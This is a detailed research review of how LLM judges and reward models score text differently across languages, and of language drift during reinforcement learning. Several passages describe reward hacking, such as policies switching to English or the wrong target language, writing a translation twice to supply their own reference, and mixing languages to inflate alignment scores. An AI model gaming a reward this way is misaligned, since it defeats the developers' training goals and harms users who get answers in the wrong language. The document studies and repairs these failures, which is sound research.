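Zhou and colleagues took 400 of the benchmark's prompts, each with its worse response, in English and 22 other languages. They used the worse responses because good ones often receive the top score, which would hide differences between languages. Four LLM judges rated each response from 1 to 5, and four reward models gave it a numerical score, which the researchers put on a common scale. These are the averages for ten of the languages:

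| Language | LLM judges (1–5) | Reward models (common scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | 0.21 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For reward models, the Spearman correlation between a language's score and its share of web text was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The pattern was weaker for the judges. "Lower-resource" is relative here, since in the paper's classification Hindi and Arabic are high-resource and Greek, Hebrew and Ukrainian are mid-resource.

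The graders agreed more on which languages were near the top and bottom than on the full order. The averages for two reward models built on the same Llama model had a correlation of 0.59, but some pairs built on different models had correlations near zero.

The study's test statistics imply that language accounted for only 0.6% to 6.5% of the variation in scores, depending on the grader. Most of the variation came from differences between the items. That variation largely disappears when GRPO compares several similar responses to one prompt, so a small language effect could still determine which responses it reinforces.

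A language effect also matters when developers apply one cut-off to every language. Zhou and colleagues set each grader's cut-off at its median score, so that half of all responses would pass. Among the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates reached 43 percentage points. This figure seems to be an average over models, because one reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, had a 44-point gap on safety prompts, where it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

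One of those prompts was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better response challenges the assumption in the question, and the worse one accepts it. The reward model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse response −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. Its ranking accuracy on safety prompts was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who checked only ranking accuracy would have had little reason to expect the scores to differ this much.

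Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on safety and difficult chat prompts with two judges that they call frontier models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, although Qwen3-32B is smaller than two of the four original judges. Lower-resource languages again scored higher, with Spearman correlations between −0.58 and −0.73. The gap in pass rates was 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B. The pattern therefore extends to other judges, but these results don't show that it holds for the strongest current models.

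Subtracting each language's average score reduced the gap in the reward models' pass rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average, so a constant offset for each language explains most of the gap. Particular responses scoring unusually high or low in particular languages accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores.

This correction also requires knowing the language of each text. When the researchers put English text around Hindi prompts, a language detector labelled 44% of the mixtures as English. Under the English threshold, 75% of the mixtures passed, compared with 50% of pure English or pure Hindi texts under the threshold for their own language.

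Three features of the study make the cause of the score differences uncertain:

- The judges received their instructions in the same language as the response, so the language of the instructions may have changed how strictly they scored. The reward models received no instructions, so this does not affect them.
- English was the only language without translation, so a preference for translated text could have lowered its rank, though not that of French or Italian.
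- The absolute scores cover only the worse responses, so good ones might show a different pattern.

*CROCO* found much smaller differences. Its reward model scored responses that EuroLLM-9B wrote in seven European languages, including English. Average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of about six. The responses were not translations of each other, so the reward model could have favored a language in which EuroLLM-9B wrote worse without the averages showing it. The study also left out the languages that scored highest in Zhou and colleagues' tests, such as Greek, Hebrew and Hindi.

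### Why would a less familiar language score higher?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that graders give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured a model's surprise at a response by adding up the negative log-probabilities of its tokens:

surprise = −Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

Languages with more total surprise had higher reward-model scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.81 for all four models combined and between 0.35 and 0.67 for individual models, though the 0.35 correlation could be due to chance.

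Zhou and colleagues used the total surprise because an average per token would hide the difficulty of languages that a model splits into many short tokens. But the total may mostly measure the number of tokens. For URM, the average surprise per token was almost the same in Hebrew (34.0) as in English (33.5), and the Hebrew total was 2.6 times as high because the text had about 2.6 times as many tokens. A reward model that favoured long responses could produce the same correlation.

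The averages per token are also implausibly high. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would have an average surprise of only 11.8, so the measurement may be wrong.

Measures of uncertainty that do not depend on the number of tokens give better evidence that uncertainty and high scores are correlated. The researchers had two judges evaluate each response five times and measured how much the five judgments differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement again had higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. URM calculates five separate quality ratings, and disagreement among them correlated with the score at 0.73.

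However, uncertainty does not fully explain the language effect. Zhou and colleagues predicted each reward model's scores from total surprise, then added language as a predictor. This improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task type, although in 12 of them language explained less than 5% of the variation in scores.

They also checked whether more surprising responses scored higher within a single language. Such responses usually scored higher on reasoning and safety prompts, but three of the four reward models scored them lower on chat prompts. This reversal doesn't fit a general rule that uncertainty raises scores.

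Another possible explanation is that graders detect fewer faults in languages they process less accurately. A bad response would then score higher in Greek than in English. A good one might score lower because the grader also misses its strengths, so Greek scores would move toward the middle. Some of the study's results fit this explanation. After the researchers subtracted each language's average, scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. They could test the explanation by comparing average scores for the better responses across languages, since they must have scored those responses to calculate ranking accuracy.

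This explanation might also resolve a conflict with earlier research. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites four 2025 studies in which LLM judges gave lower scores to text in lower-resource languages, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found. Both results could be correct if those studies used mostly good responses. The direction of the bias in absolute scores remains uncertain until someone tests good and bad responses together.

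### Choosing between responses in different languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* directly tested how judges choose between answers in different languages. The researchers used multiple-choice exam questions from MMMLU, which were professionally translated. For each question, the judge saw a correct answer in one language and an incorrect answer in another, and one of the two languages was always English. The researchers instructed the judges to ignore the language of the answers. They ran each comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer, except with GPT-5.1, where they used one order to save money.

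They measured the preference for English as

accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

A judge with no language preference would have a value of zero. A judge that was right 90% of the time when the English answer was correct and 70% of the time when the Korean answer was correct would have a 20-point preference for English.

When the question was in English, the judges usually preferred English answers. This could reflect a preference for English or for answers in the same language as the question. Questions in the other language distinguish these two explanations, and the results varied by judge. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always preferred English answers, while M-Prometheus, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always preferred answers in the language of the question. For others, such as Prometheus 2, the preference depended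 on the language.

The researchers conclude that most judges favour English answers, which is true on average across English and non-English questions. But the results for non-English questions alone are much less uniform, and only those matter to someone training a model to answer Thai questions in Thai.

A judge might also favour English because English text is more predictable to it. The researchers tested this by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model. For M-Prometheus, answers with lower perplexity were somewhat more likely to win, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. But the languages of the two answers still helped predict its choice after the researchers controlled for perplexity, especially in Yoruba.

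These tests used short exam answers and LLM judges. Zhang and colleagues studied reward models and longer responses. They took 100 questions about cultural knowledge in each of ten languages, kept the question as it was, and translated the response into the other languages. They then calculated a consistency score,

consistency = e^(−k·|Δ|)

where Δ is the change in the reward from the response in the question's own language, and k sets how quickly consistency falls as the change grows. A reward model that ignored the response's language would score 1.

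None of the five reward models was fully consistent, though those better at judging cultural content were also more consistent. The best of them, the same Skywork model that *CROCO* used, was fairly consistent for Chinese questions. Two weaker models, based on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, favoured English responses. The consistency score uses the size of Δ but not its sign, so it cannot show which language a model favours.

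The researchers also report that the reward always fell when a response was changed to a language that didn't match the question's. They attribute this to training data in which questions and responses share a language. The two models that favour English presumably penalise a mismatched response less if it is in English than if it is in another language. The penalty would discourage a policy from switching out of the user's language.

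In a related test with Arabic, Chinese and Spanish material, Zhang and colleagues measured how reward models' scores changed when a response's meaning or form changed. One edit changed the central cultural fact, for example by describing Chinese society as individualist instead of collectivist. The others kept the meaning but translated the response, reworded it or removed the name of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact changed. The weaker models' scores changed more with the edits to form, so a policy trained against them could gain more reward by adjusting its style or language than by getting the facts right.

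### How can these findings all be true?

The studies compare different combinations of question and response. Suppose a grader gives one good response these scores:

| | Response in English | Response in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 6 | 3 |
| Question in Hindi | 8 | 7 |

Zhou and colleagues would compare the English conversation, which scores 6, with the Hindi one, which scores 7, and conclude that the grader is more generous in Hindi. *Fairness or Fluency?* would compare responses to the same question and find a preference for English in both rows. If a worse response always scored one point lower, the grader's ranking accuracy would also be perfect in each language. All three findings can therefore hold for the same grader.

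GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so only the bottom row matters for a Hindi question. The English response scores one point higher there, which would push the policy toward English whenever a group contained responses in both languages. If the English response scored 5 instead of 8, as it might under the mismatch penalty that Zhang and colleagues describe, the reward would keep the policy responding in Hindi. The higher score for the Hindi conversation would make no difference in either case, because an offset shared by every response in a group cancels out.

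The absolute scores would matter more if the generous scoring depended only on the response's language. Responses in Greek or Hindi would then have an advantage even for English questions, and training could pull a policy toward lower-resource languages. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, because they changed the language of the question and response together.

Models often slip into English when answering a question in another language, but they rarely answer an English question in Greek, so training has few such responses to reinforce. A bias toward English therefore has more opportunities to affect training than an equally large bias toward Greek.

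Absolute scores can also affect training when developers have a model write many responses, keep those above a fixed score and train on them. At the pass rates in the safety example, they would keep almost three times as many Ukrainian responses as English ones from equal numbers of each. Because the Ukrainian responses were worse, the Ukrainian training data would contain more bad examples. The model might then become less safe in Ukrainian without changing the language it writes in.

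Ranking errors make learning less reliable. A reward model with 64% accuracy in Hebrew would favour the wrong response in about one pair in three, compared with about one in eight at 88% accuracy. These errors could contribute to drift indirectly if the policy improved faster in English, where the reward is more accurate, and then began to use English more often on Hebrew questions.

Scoring studies cannot confirm these predictions about training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may learn to "gain higher rewards simply by shifting languages", but neither they nor *Fairness or Fluency?* trained a model to test this. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with GRPO against 17 reward models, but they measured the quality of the responses on cultural questions, not the language the policies used. They describe one further run as an early example of reward hacking because its score on test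 questions fell. But the training reward also fell after about step 100, so the policy was not gaining reward by doing something the designer didn't want.

A direct test would start with a policy that sometimes answers Hindi questions in English. Researchers could have the grader score each response in both Hindi and English, keeping the question in Hindi, to see which language gets higher scores. They could then train the policy against that grader and check whether the share of responses in English changed in the direction the scores predicted.

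## What happens when a model is trained against a reward that is stronger in another language?

Human preference data is expensive to collect, and most of it is in English. Developers who want better answers in Spanish or Korean can save a lot of work by reusing a reward model trained on English data. If that reward model pulls policies toward English, the effect should appear when they are trained to answer in other languages. Three studies from 2024 tried this or something close to it, and all three found that answers in other languages improved.

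### Reward models borrowed from another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained six reward models to score summaries, each on human ratings in a different language. They then used each reward model to train summarising policies in all six languages by reinforcement learning. The policies had already learned to summarise in their own languages from examples. For the English and Spanish policies, fluent speakers compared the new summaries with those the same policy had written before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often they preferred the new ones:

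| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
| German | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| English | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Each figure is based on about 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly six points. All twelve figures are therefore clearly above 50%, but most of the differences between reward models are too small to interpret.

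Reinforcement learning did not work well for the study's second task, replying in a conversation, so the researchers instead had the policy write 64 replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest. When a Spanish reward model chose among English replies, people preferred its choices to ordinary replies 71.4% of the time. When an English reward model chose among Spanish replies, the rate was only 52.0%, close to the 50% that would mean no improvement.

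Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model from another language may be harder to exploit. A Spanish reward model might arbitrarily favour certain Spanish words, which a Spanish policy can learn to use. An English reward model would instead favour certain English words, which a Spanish policy rarely writes. The evidence for this is slight, since word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models judged their own language and 63% when they judged another. The argument also assumes that the policy keeps writing Spanish, because a policy that sometimes wrote English could learn to use the favoured English words too.

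Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared English reward models with models trained on machine translations of the same 86,000 preferences. The English models' average accuracy in ranking responses was 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points higher in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Part of this advantage may come from errors in the translated training data. But the English models were weak on ordinary Chinese chat, where one was right only 54.7% of the time, compared with 68.7% for its Chinese counterpart.

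The researchers then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately in each of the four languages. The policy generated four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and the reward model selected the best and the worst. The researchers trained the policy on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one and doesn't sample new responses during training. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Training with the English reward model raised the win rate most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. In all four languages, it did at least as well as training with the target-language reward model.

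Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, kept one reward model and varied the languages of the training prompts. They started from Aya 23 8B, an open model for 23 languages, and trained it both with DPO and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the original model across all 23 languages:

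| Training prompts | RLOO wins | RLOO losses | DPO wins | DPO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 46.4% | 38.9% | 43.3% | 40.6% |
| 50,000 in five languages | 54.4% | 35.8% | 43.8% | 39.1% |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 54.0% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 37.1% |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 53.4% | 37.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% |

Training on English prompts alone slightly improved answers in the other languages. After training on five languages, the RLOO model won 54.9% of comparisons in the 18 languages it had not been trained on. This reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time on average and 87.9% in English, which suggests it was about as reliable in other languages as in English. The study is therefore a weak test of a reward that is much stronger in English.

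The study's largest RLOO run got much worse after half a pass through its data, so the table shows an earlier version. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited the reward model in languages and prompts where this was easier. They did not identify the languages, and ordinary overtraining on a single reward model could look the same.

### Did the answers stay in the right language?

The three studies are the best evidence against the idea that a reward trained on English does harm. But they mainly report win rates, and none reports how many answers were in the requested language.

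A large switch in language would probably have shown up in Wu and colleagues' human comparisons. The prompts named the language of the summary, and a Spanish reader who had asked for Spanish would presumably mark down an English summary. The KL divergence between each policy and its starting point also limits how much its language can have changed. With the English reward model, the Russian policy ended at a divergence of only 0.02. If 1% of its summaries were in English before training, at most 4% could be afterwards. The Vietnamese policy reached 3.30, which would allow a rise from 1% to about 80%. Only LLM judges evaluated the Vietnamese summaries, and they were told that both summaries were in Vietnamese.

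Hong and colleagues and Dang and colleagues relied entirely on LLM judges for their win rates. Some judges prefer English answers even to questions in another language, so a high win rate does not rule out a switch to English. Wrong-language answers were also common at the time. Marchisio and colleagues found that none of Llama 3 70B Instruct's responses to Korean prompts, and only 8% of its responses to Chinese prompts, had every line in the right language. For its successor, Llama 3.1, the figure was at least 99% in both languages. These are finished models, so the results do not show whether preference training caused or fixed the problem. Running a language detector over the saved responses from the 2024 Hong and Dang studies would show whether their policies drifted.

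*CROCO*, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, shows why drift may be less likely with DPO. They had two multilingual models write 64 responses to each prompt in seven European languages, then used a reward model trained on English preferences to form pairs, which could mix languages. Each language appeared about as often among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, so English did not win by default. With one LLM judge, the trained models beat their original versions in all seven languages. With a second, weaker judge, the smaller model's win rate fell just below 50% in Danish and English.

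In the main version of this training, the prompt was always in the language of the preferred response, so the pairs never favoured an answer in the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse with the larger model, putting the prompt in the language of the rejected response and using a preferred response in another language. Average scores on tasks such as reading comprehension fell by 1.1 to 4.7 points in six of the seven languages. The Italian average rose by 7.3 points, but there were only a few Italian tests, and their results varied widely. Mismatched pairs can therefore lower task performance, but these scores don't measure whether the model began answering in the wrong language.

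DPO also lacks the feedback loop that makes drift compound under GRPO. Its preference pairs come from the policy before training, so a slight rise in English answers does not produce more English answers for the reward model to favour. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that scored new responses during training, with almost no improvement. They attribute this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases, but they tested it only on Danish tasks and with fewer responses per prompt.

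### Rewards that ignored the language of the answer

The clearest evidence of harm to the answers users read comes from Raj and colleagues at the company Gnani.AI, who trained a model with 30 billion parameters (about 3 billion active per token) to work in English and eight Indian languages. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote in the requested script at least 93.5% of the time. They then trained it with GRPO on mathematics, structured data, multiple-choice questions, and tasks for a workplace assistant that uses software tools. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer.

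After 40 updates, the model did better on most tests, including many in Indian languages. The exceptions included XQuAD, a test in which the model reads a passage and answers with a short piece of it. The F1 score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer. It rose by 11.71 points to 78.86 in English but fell by 19.32 points to 17.19 in the Indian languages. The task and scoring rule were the same in both cases, so the training cannot simply have made the model worse at finding answers in a passage.

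After this training, the model answered 91.7% of the Indian-language questions in English, up from 8.7% before. An English answer shares few words with a correct answer in Hindi or Tamil, so it would score close to zero even if its content were right. The fall in F1 may therefore mostly reflect the change of language rather than a poorer understanding of the passages.

However, the size of the switch is uncertain. Only 8.3% of the later answers were not in English, yet 12.9% exactly matched the correct Indian-language answer. Some of those matches must have been counted as English, perhaps because they were numbers or names in Latin letters. Another table in the paper lists 80.0% of this model's answers on the same test as mostly in Indian script, although according to its caption, this was not measured for this model. The value may belong to another row. If it is correct, most answers were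 still in Indian languages, and the fall in F1 needs a different explanation.

Other results are also consistent with a change in how the model answers. It improved by 21.81 points on one Indian-language multiple-choice test, where an answer is only a letter. It also improved at translating from English into Indian languages, so it had not lost the ability to write them. Its 36-point gain on the mathematics benchmark MATH came largely from formatting. The share of answers in the required box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%.

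### Why did Latin script earn more reward?

To see whether the rewards favoured English, Raj and colleagues looked at groups in which the model had answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indian scripts. For each group g, they calculated

d_g = mean reward of Latin-script answers − mean reward of Indian-script answers

The average over 1,148 groups was 0.168, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.149 to 0.187. The gap differed greatly between tasks:

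| Task | Average advantage of Latin script |
|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.259 |
| Workplace assistant | 0.248 |
| Multiple choice | 0.103 |
| Mathematics | 0.001 |

Structured data and the workplace assistant accounted for about 95% of the total. In both, a correct output can consist of field names and commands in English, even when the prompt is in Hindi. Rewarding Latin script may therefore have been appropriate on these tasks, where an answer in Hindi script was more likely to have the wrong format. The harm would come if the model also switched to Latin script on ordinary questions, where a user who writes in Hindi expects Hindi. Mathematics, the only task with a judge, showed almost no gap, so there is little sign here of a grader favouring English regardless of the quality of the answer.

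The gap is only an association, because answers in different scripts can also differ in correctness, format or length. The average leaves out short answers, which provide little evidence about language. Including them reduces the gap to 0.066 and gives Indian scripts the advantage in mathematics. The records are also incomplete and come mostly from early in training. A second run, also with partial records, gave a gap of 0.115. The researchers have not scored translations of the same answers to isolate the effect of script.

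### Adding a reward for the right script

Raj and colleagues trained a second model from the same starting point. They kept the original tasks and added one in which the model follows instructions in Indian languages. Its reward was

R = R_task + 0.3 R_lang − 0.3 R_rep

R_task is the share of the prompt's instructions that the answer satisfies, R_lang is the share of the answer's words in the target script, and R_rep penalises repetition. A language detector separates languages that share a script, such as Hindi and Marathi. R_lang applies only to the final answer, so the model could reason in English without a penalty.

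The table compares the starting model, the first model and this second one:

| Test | Start | No language reward | With language reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, Indian languages (F1) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 50.4 |
| Instructions in Hindi | 52.7 | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| Instructions about a source text, Indian languages | 40.5 | 33.1 | 60.0 |
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
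| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |

The second model recovered everything the first had lost in the Indian languages, but it was worse at programming, competition mathematics and general knowledge. The language reward may not have caused either change, because the researchers also altered the mix of tasks, the number of responses per prompt and the way GRPO scales small differences in reward, and they trained each model only once. Practice at following instructions in Indian languages could explain the recovery even without a reward for script.

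The language reward did not reliably keep answers in the right script. On a translated instruction-following test, the share of output in the right script fell from 95.1% before training to 84.6% after, although the model followed many more of the instructions. The reward may have prevented a larger fall, but checking this would require an otherwise identical run without it.

The formula suggests one reason why the script bonus was not enough. Suppose a prompt contains three instructions. An English answer that satisfies all three earns 1.0, while a Hindi answer that satisfies two earns 0.67 for the task and 0.3 for its script, or 0.97 in total. If the model follows instructions more reliably in English, the reward can still favour English. The model's output language also depended heavily on how the prompt specified it. The share of output in Hindi script rose from 38.4% to 90.5% over 20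 updates when prompts named Hindi, but stayed near zero when they only implied it.

### When the rewarded language spreads too far

A reward for Indian languages can also cause drift in the opposite direction. When Raj and colleagues trained only on Indian-language data and rewarded only Indian languages, the model began to answer English prompts in Indian scripts. Nothing in that training distinguished "use the language of the prompt" from "use an Indian script". The researchers therefore made English prompts 9.9% of the final mixture. They do not report how often the unwanted answers occurred before or after this change.

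Dobler and colleagues measured a similar effect in hidden reasoning. They trained some models on prompts in a single language, with a bonus for reasoning in that language. When the prompt was in the training language, these models reasoned in it 94.9% of the time. When the prompt was in a language absent from training, they still used the training language 51.0% of the time, and the language of the prompt only 35.0%. Models that received the same kind of bonus in eleven languages consistently reasoned in the language of the prompt, even in languages they had not trained on. Training on a variety of languages therefore seems to help a model learn the general rule of reasoning in the prompt's language.

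After training with a bonus for English reasoning on prompts in one language, models reasoned in English almost as often on prompts in other languages (89.7%) as on prompts in the training language (90.7%).

### Training against a judge that reads the whole answer

In a second round of training, Raj and colleagues replaced the task rewards with an LLM judge, which can take an answer's language into account. They built the judge from about 263,000 preference examples, 72.4% of them from their own Indian-language data. It compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and gave each a score. They started with the model trained with the language reward and trained it against this judge for 20 updates. One version of the reward also added 0.25 when the answer's script matched the prompt's and subtracted 0.15 for a clear mismatch.

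With that version, F1 on the Indian-language XQuAD questions fell from 50.44 to 17.67, about as low as after training with no language reward. Without the script bonus, it fell to 19.34. Over the same updates, the model became slightly better at following instructions about a source text in Indian languages, with its score rising from 60.0 to 64.0 when the bonus was included.

Longer answers are a better explanation for the fall in F1 than a preference for English, which is unlikely because most of the judge's training data was in Indian languages and one version of the reward penalised the wrong script. Raj and colleagues suggest that a judge of helpfulness may score a full explanation above a short quotation, though they did not test this. Long answers get low F1 scores even when they are right: if the correct answer has three words and the model includes them in a reply of 30 words, the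 score is only 18. F1 could therefore have fallen this far even if the model kept finding the right answers in the right language.

Judge training from the first model, which had no language reward, supports this in part. The median answer on XQuAD grew from 14 characters to 153 after 50 updates. But the language of the answers also varied. With the script bonus, 11.2% of answers were mostly in Indian script after 40 updates and 53.1% after 50. Because the share changed this much within ten updates, comparing single saved versions gives little evidence about the effect of the bonus.

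In a third round, the researchers undid most of the damage without any reward by using distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's next-token probabilities. The student was the judge-trained model, and the teacher was the earlier model it had started from. After 20 updates, F1 had risen from 17.67 to 47.13, close to the teacher's 50.44, and 83.2% of the answers were mostly in Indian script. The researchers tested the result only on XQuAD, so whether the student kept its gains from the judge is unknown. The method also requires a saved model that still behaves well, and the student can inherit that model's faults, including any tendency to use the wrong script.

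## Can a model earn reward by writing in the wrong language or a mixture?

A model can earn reward by writing in the wrong language or a mixture, and the clearest cases come from machine translation. An English answer to a Hindi question may still contain the right fact, but Korean text fails as a Chinese translation, however good the Korean is. There is also little doubt about the designer's purpose in translation, whereas doubt about it made some of the earlier cases hard to classify.

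### High scores for the wrong language

Most translation metrics compare a model's output with a human translation. Many lower-resource languages have few human translations, so developers turn to a quality estimation model, which scores an output using only the source text. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that training against such a model could raise the reward while the translations got worse, because some incorrect translations received high scores. The researchers wrote rules to detect and penalize these translations.

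Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found that outputs in the wrong language can also score well. They show four faulty translations of an English sentence about making gymnastics safer for athletes. The target language was Chinese. Two leading quality estimation models, xCOMET and MetricX, gave them these scores:

| Output | xCOMET (best: 100) | MetricX (worst: −25, best: 0) |
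|---|---|---|
| A Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause | 81.06 | −2.05 |
| A Chinese translation written out twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |

The paper prints the second xCOMET score as −99.19, but the scale has no negative values, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake.

The Korean text conveys the meaning of the source fairly well. MetricX receives only the source sentence and the output, so its score cannot reflect which language the user wanted. The problem comes from this missing language check and does not require any bias toward Korean or English.

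The repeated translation exploits a different weakness. Both scoring models can also use a human reference, which developers append to the same input. A policy that writes its translation twice therefore supplies its own reference, which matches the translation exactly. In the example, the translation gets the names of both sports organisations wrong and still scores 89.97. Liu and colleagues saw this trick in every output of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but not in models with 8 billion.

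The examples do not include a score for a good Chinese translation, so they show that faulty outputs can score well, but not that faulty outputs score higher than correct ones. The training results are better evidence for that second claim.

### From 8% to 92% in the wrong language

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that translates between about 100 languages. They chose language pairs in which the model was weak but not hopeless, and sampled eight translations of each sentence. One run used the MetricX score as the only reward, and two others added the repairs described below. The table shows the results, including quality scores for translations from seven test languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU adapted to many languages. In the xCOMET figures, any output in the wrong language receives the lowest possible score.

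| Reward | Wrong language | Length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human translations | 0% | 62.0 | | |

When MetricX was the only reward, the model almost stopped translating into the requested language. This meets Laidlaw and colleagues' test for reward hacking, because the trained model was far worse at the task than the original. The average xCOMET score of 0.01 suggests that even the few outputs in the right language were worthless, unless that average and the share of outputs in the right language cover different languages.

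If the original 7.67% of wrong-language outputs were spread evenly, about 47% of groups of eight would contain at least one. In such a group, MetricX would likely score a fluent English paraphrase higher than, for example, a clumsy Swahili translation. That is enough to start the self-reinforcing drift described earlier, which a KL penalty with β = 0.01 did not prevent.

In some language pairs, the model ended up repeating the source sentence. This could partly explain why outputs shrank to 40 tokens, since most of the source languages were well-resourced, and tokenisers tend to split text in such languages into fewer tokens.

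### Repairing the translation reward

The repaired method, called WALAR, uses this reward:

r = −25 if the output is in the wrong language

r = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score otherwise

The first check is a language gate. GlotLID, the language detector introduced earlier, labels the output's language. If the label isn't the target language, the output gets the lowest score MetricX can give, so a translation into the right language can never score below one that fails the gate.

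The gate alone cut the share of outputs in the wrong language to 3.96%, but spBLEU ended at 12.38, lower than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-translation (adding content that is not in the source), which MetricX often fails to penalise. The outputs were longer than human translations, but the original model's were longer still, so length alone cannot explain the fall. The xCOMET score rose while spBLEU fell, perhaps because xCOMET and MetricX miss similar errors.

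The word-alignment score is meant to catch added and missing content. An embedding model represents each word by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The method pairs a source word with a translated word if each is a sufficiently close match for the other. Precision is the share of translated words that have a partner, and recall is the share of source words that have one. The score combines them:

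F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a source sentence and its translation have 20 words each, with 16 matched pairs. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8, so the alignment score adds 16 points to the reward. If the model then adds ten invented words, precision falls to 16/30 and F1 to 0.64, so the alignment score adds only 12.8 points. This 3.2-point loss is larger than the differences between the MetricX scores of the four faulty outputs above.

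However, word alignment gives the model a new way to hack the reward, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. If the model left the four unmatched words in the source language, all 20 words would have partners and the alignment score would rise from 16 to 20 points, so the reward would favour a mixture of languages. In preliminary experiments, GlotLID could not reliably detect such mixtures.

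Liu and colleagues therefore added MaskLID, which finds code-switched segments and masks them before the language check and the alignment. In the example, the four copied words no longer earn credit, and their source words count as untranslated, so recall returns to 0.8.

With the full reward, LLaMAX's average spBLEU score over all 1,414 language directions tested rose from 17.27 to 19.49. Gemini 3 Flash also scored the translations against human references, and the average rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Two other models improved less, by 0.5 and 1.0 spBLEU points. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred LLaMAX's translations from after training in 42% of cases and those from before training in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

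The human comparisons matter because training against a metric can inflate scores on that metric. Increasing the weight on word alignment from 0 to 20 raised spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 on the validation data, but made the MetricX average slightly worse. At a weight of 25, all the scores were worse than at 20. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than MetricX, so their fix still depends on that judgment.

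The evidence is stronger for full switches than for mixtures. GlotLID is both the gate during training and the language detector in the evaluation, and it is known to miss code-switching, so the final 4.44% may leave out some mixed translations. The main ablation removes parts of the reward to see what each contributes, but it does not test the method without masking.

Rewards based on similarity of meaning have the same weakness. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model raised its score for semantic similarity by writing vague paraphrases or copying source words. The repair combined COMET, a learned metric, with BLEU, which requires matching words. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) anticipates the problem. Its reward uses a multilingual embedding model, which can give a high score to mixed text if the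 meaning is right, so it adds a check on the script:

R = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × language consistency

Consistency is 1 for text in one script and 0 for a mixture. A mixed output would need a similarity score 0.67 higher to make up for the penalty. The penalty is less strict than WALAR's gate, but a difference that large should be rare among reasonable translations.

### A readability score that favoured English

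Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Chinese or Japanese and to make the translations easy to read. For Japanese, the reward was the sum of BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. Llama-3.2-3B first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters.

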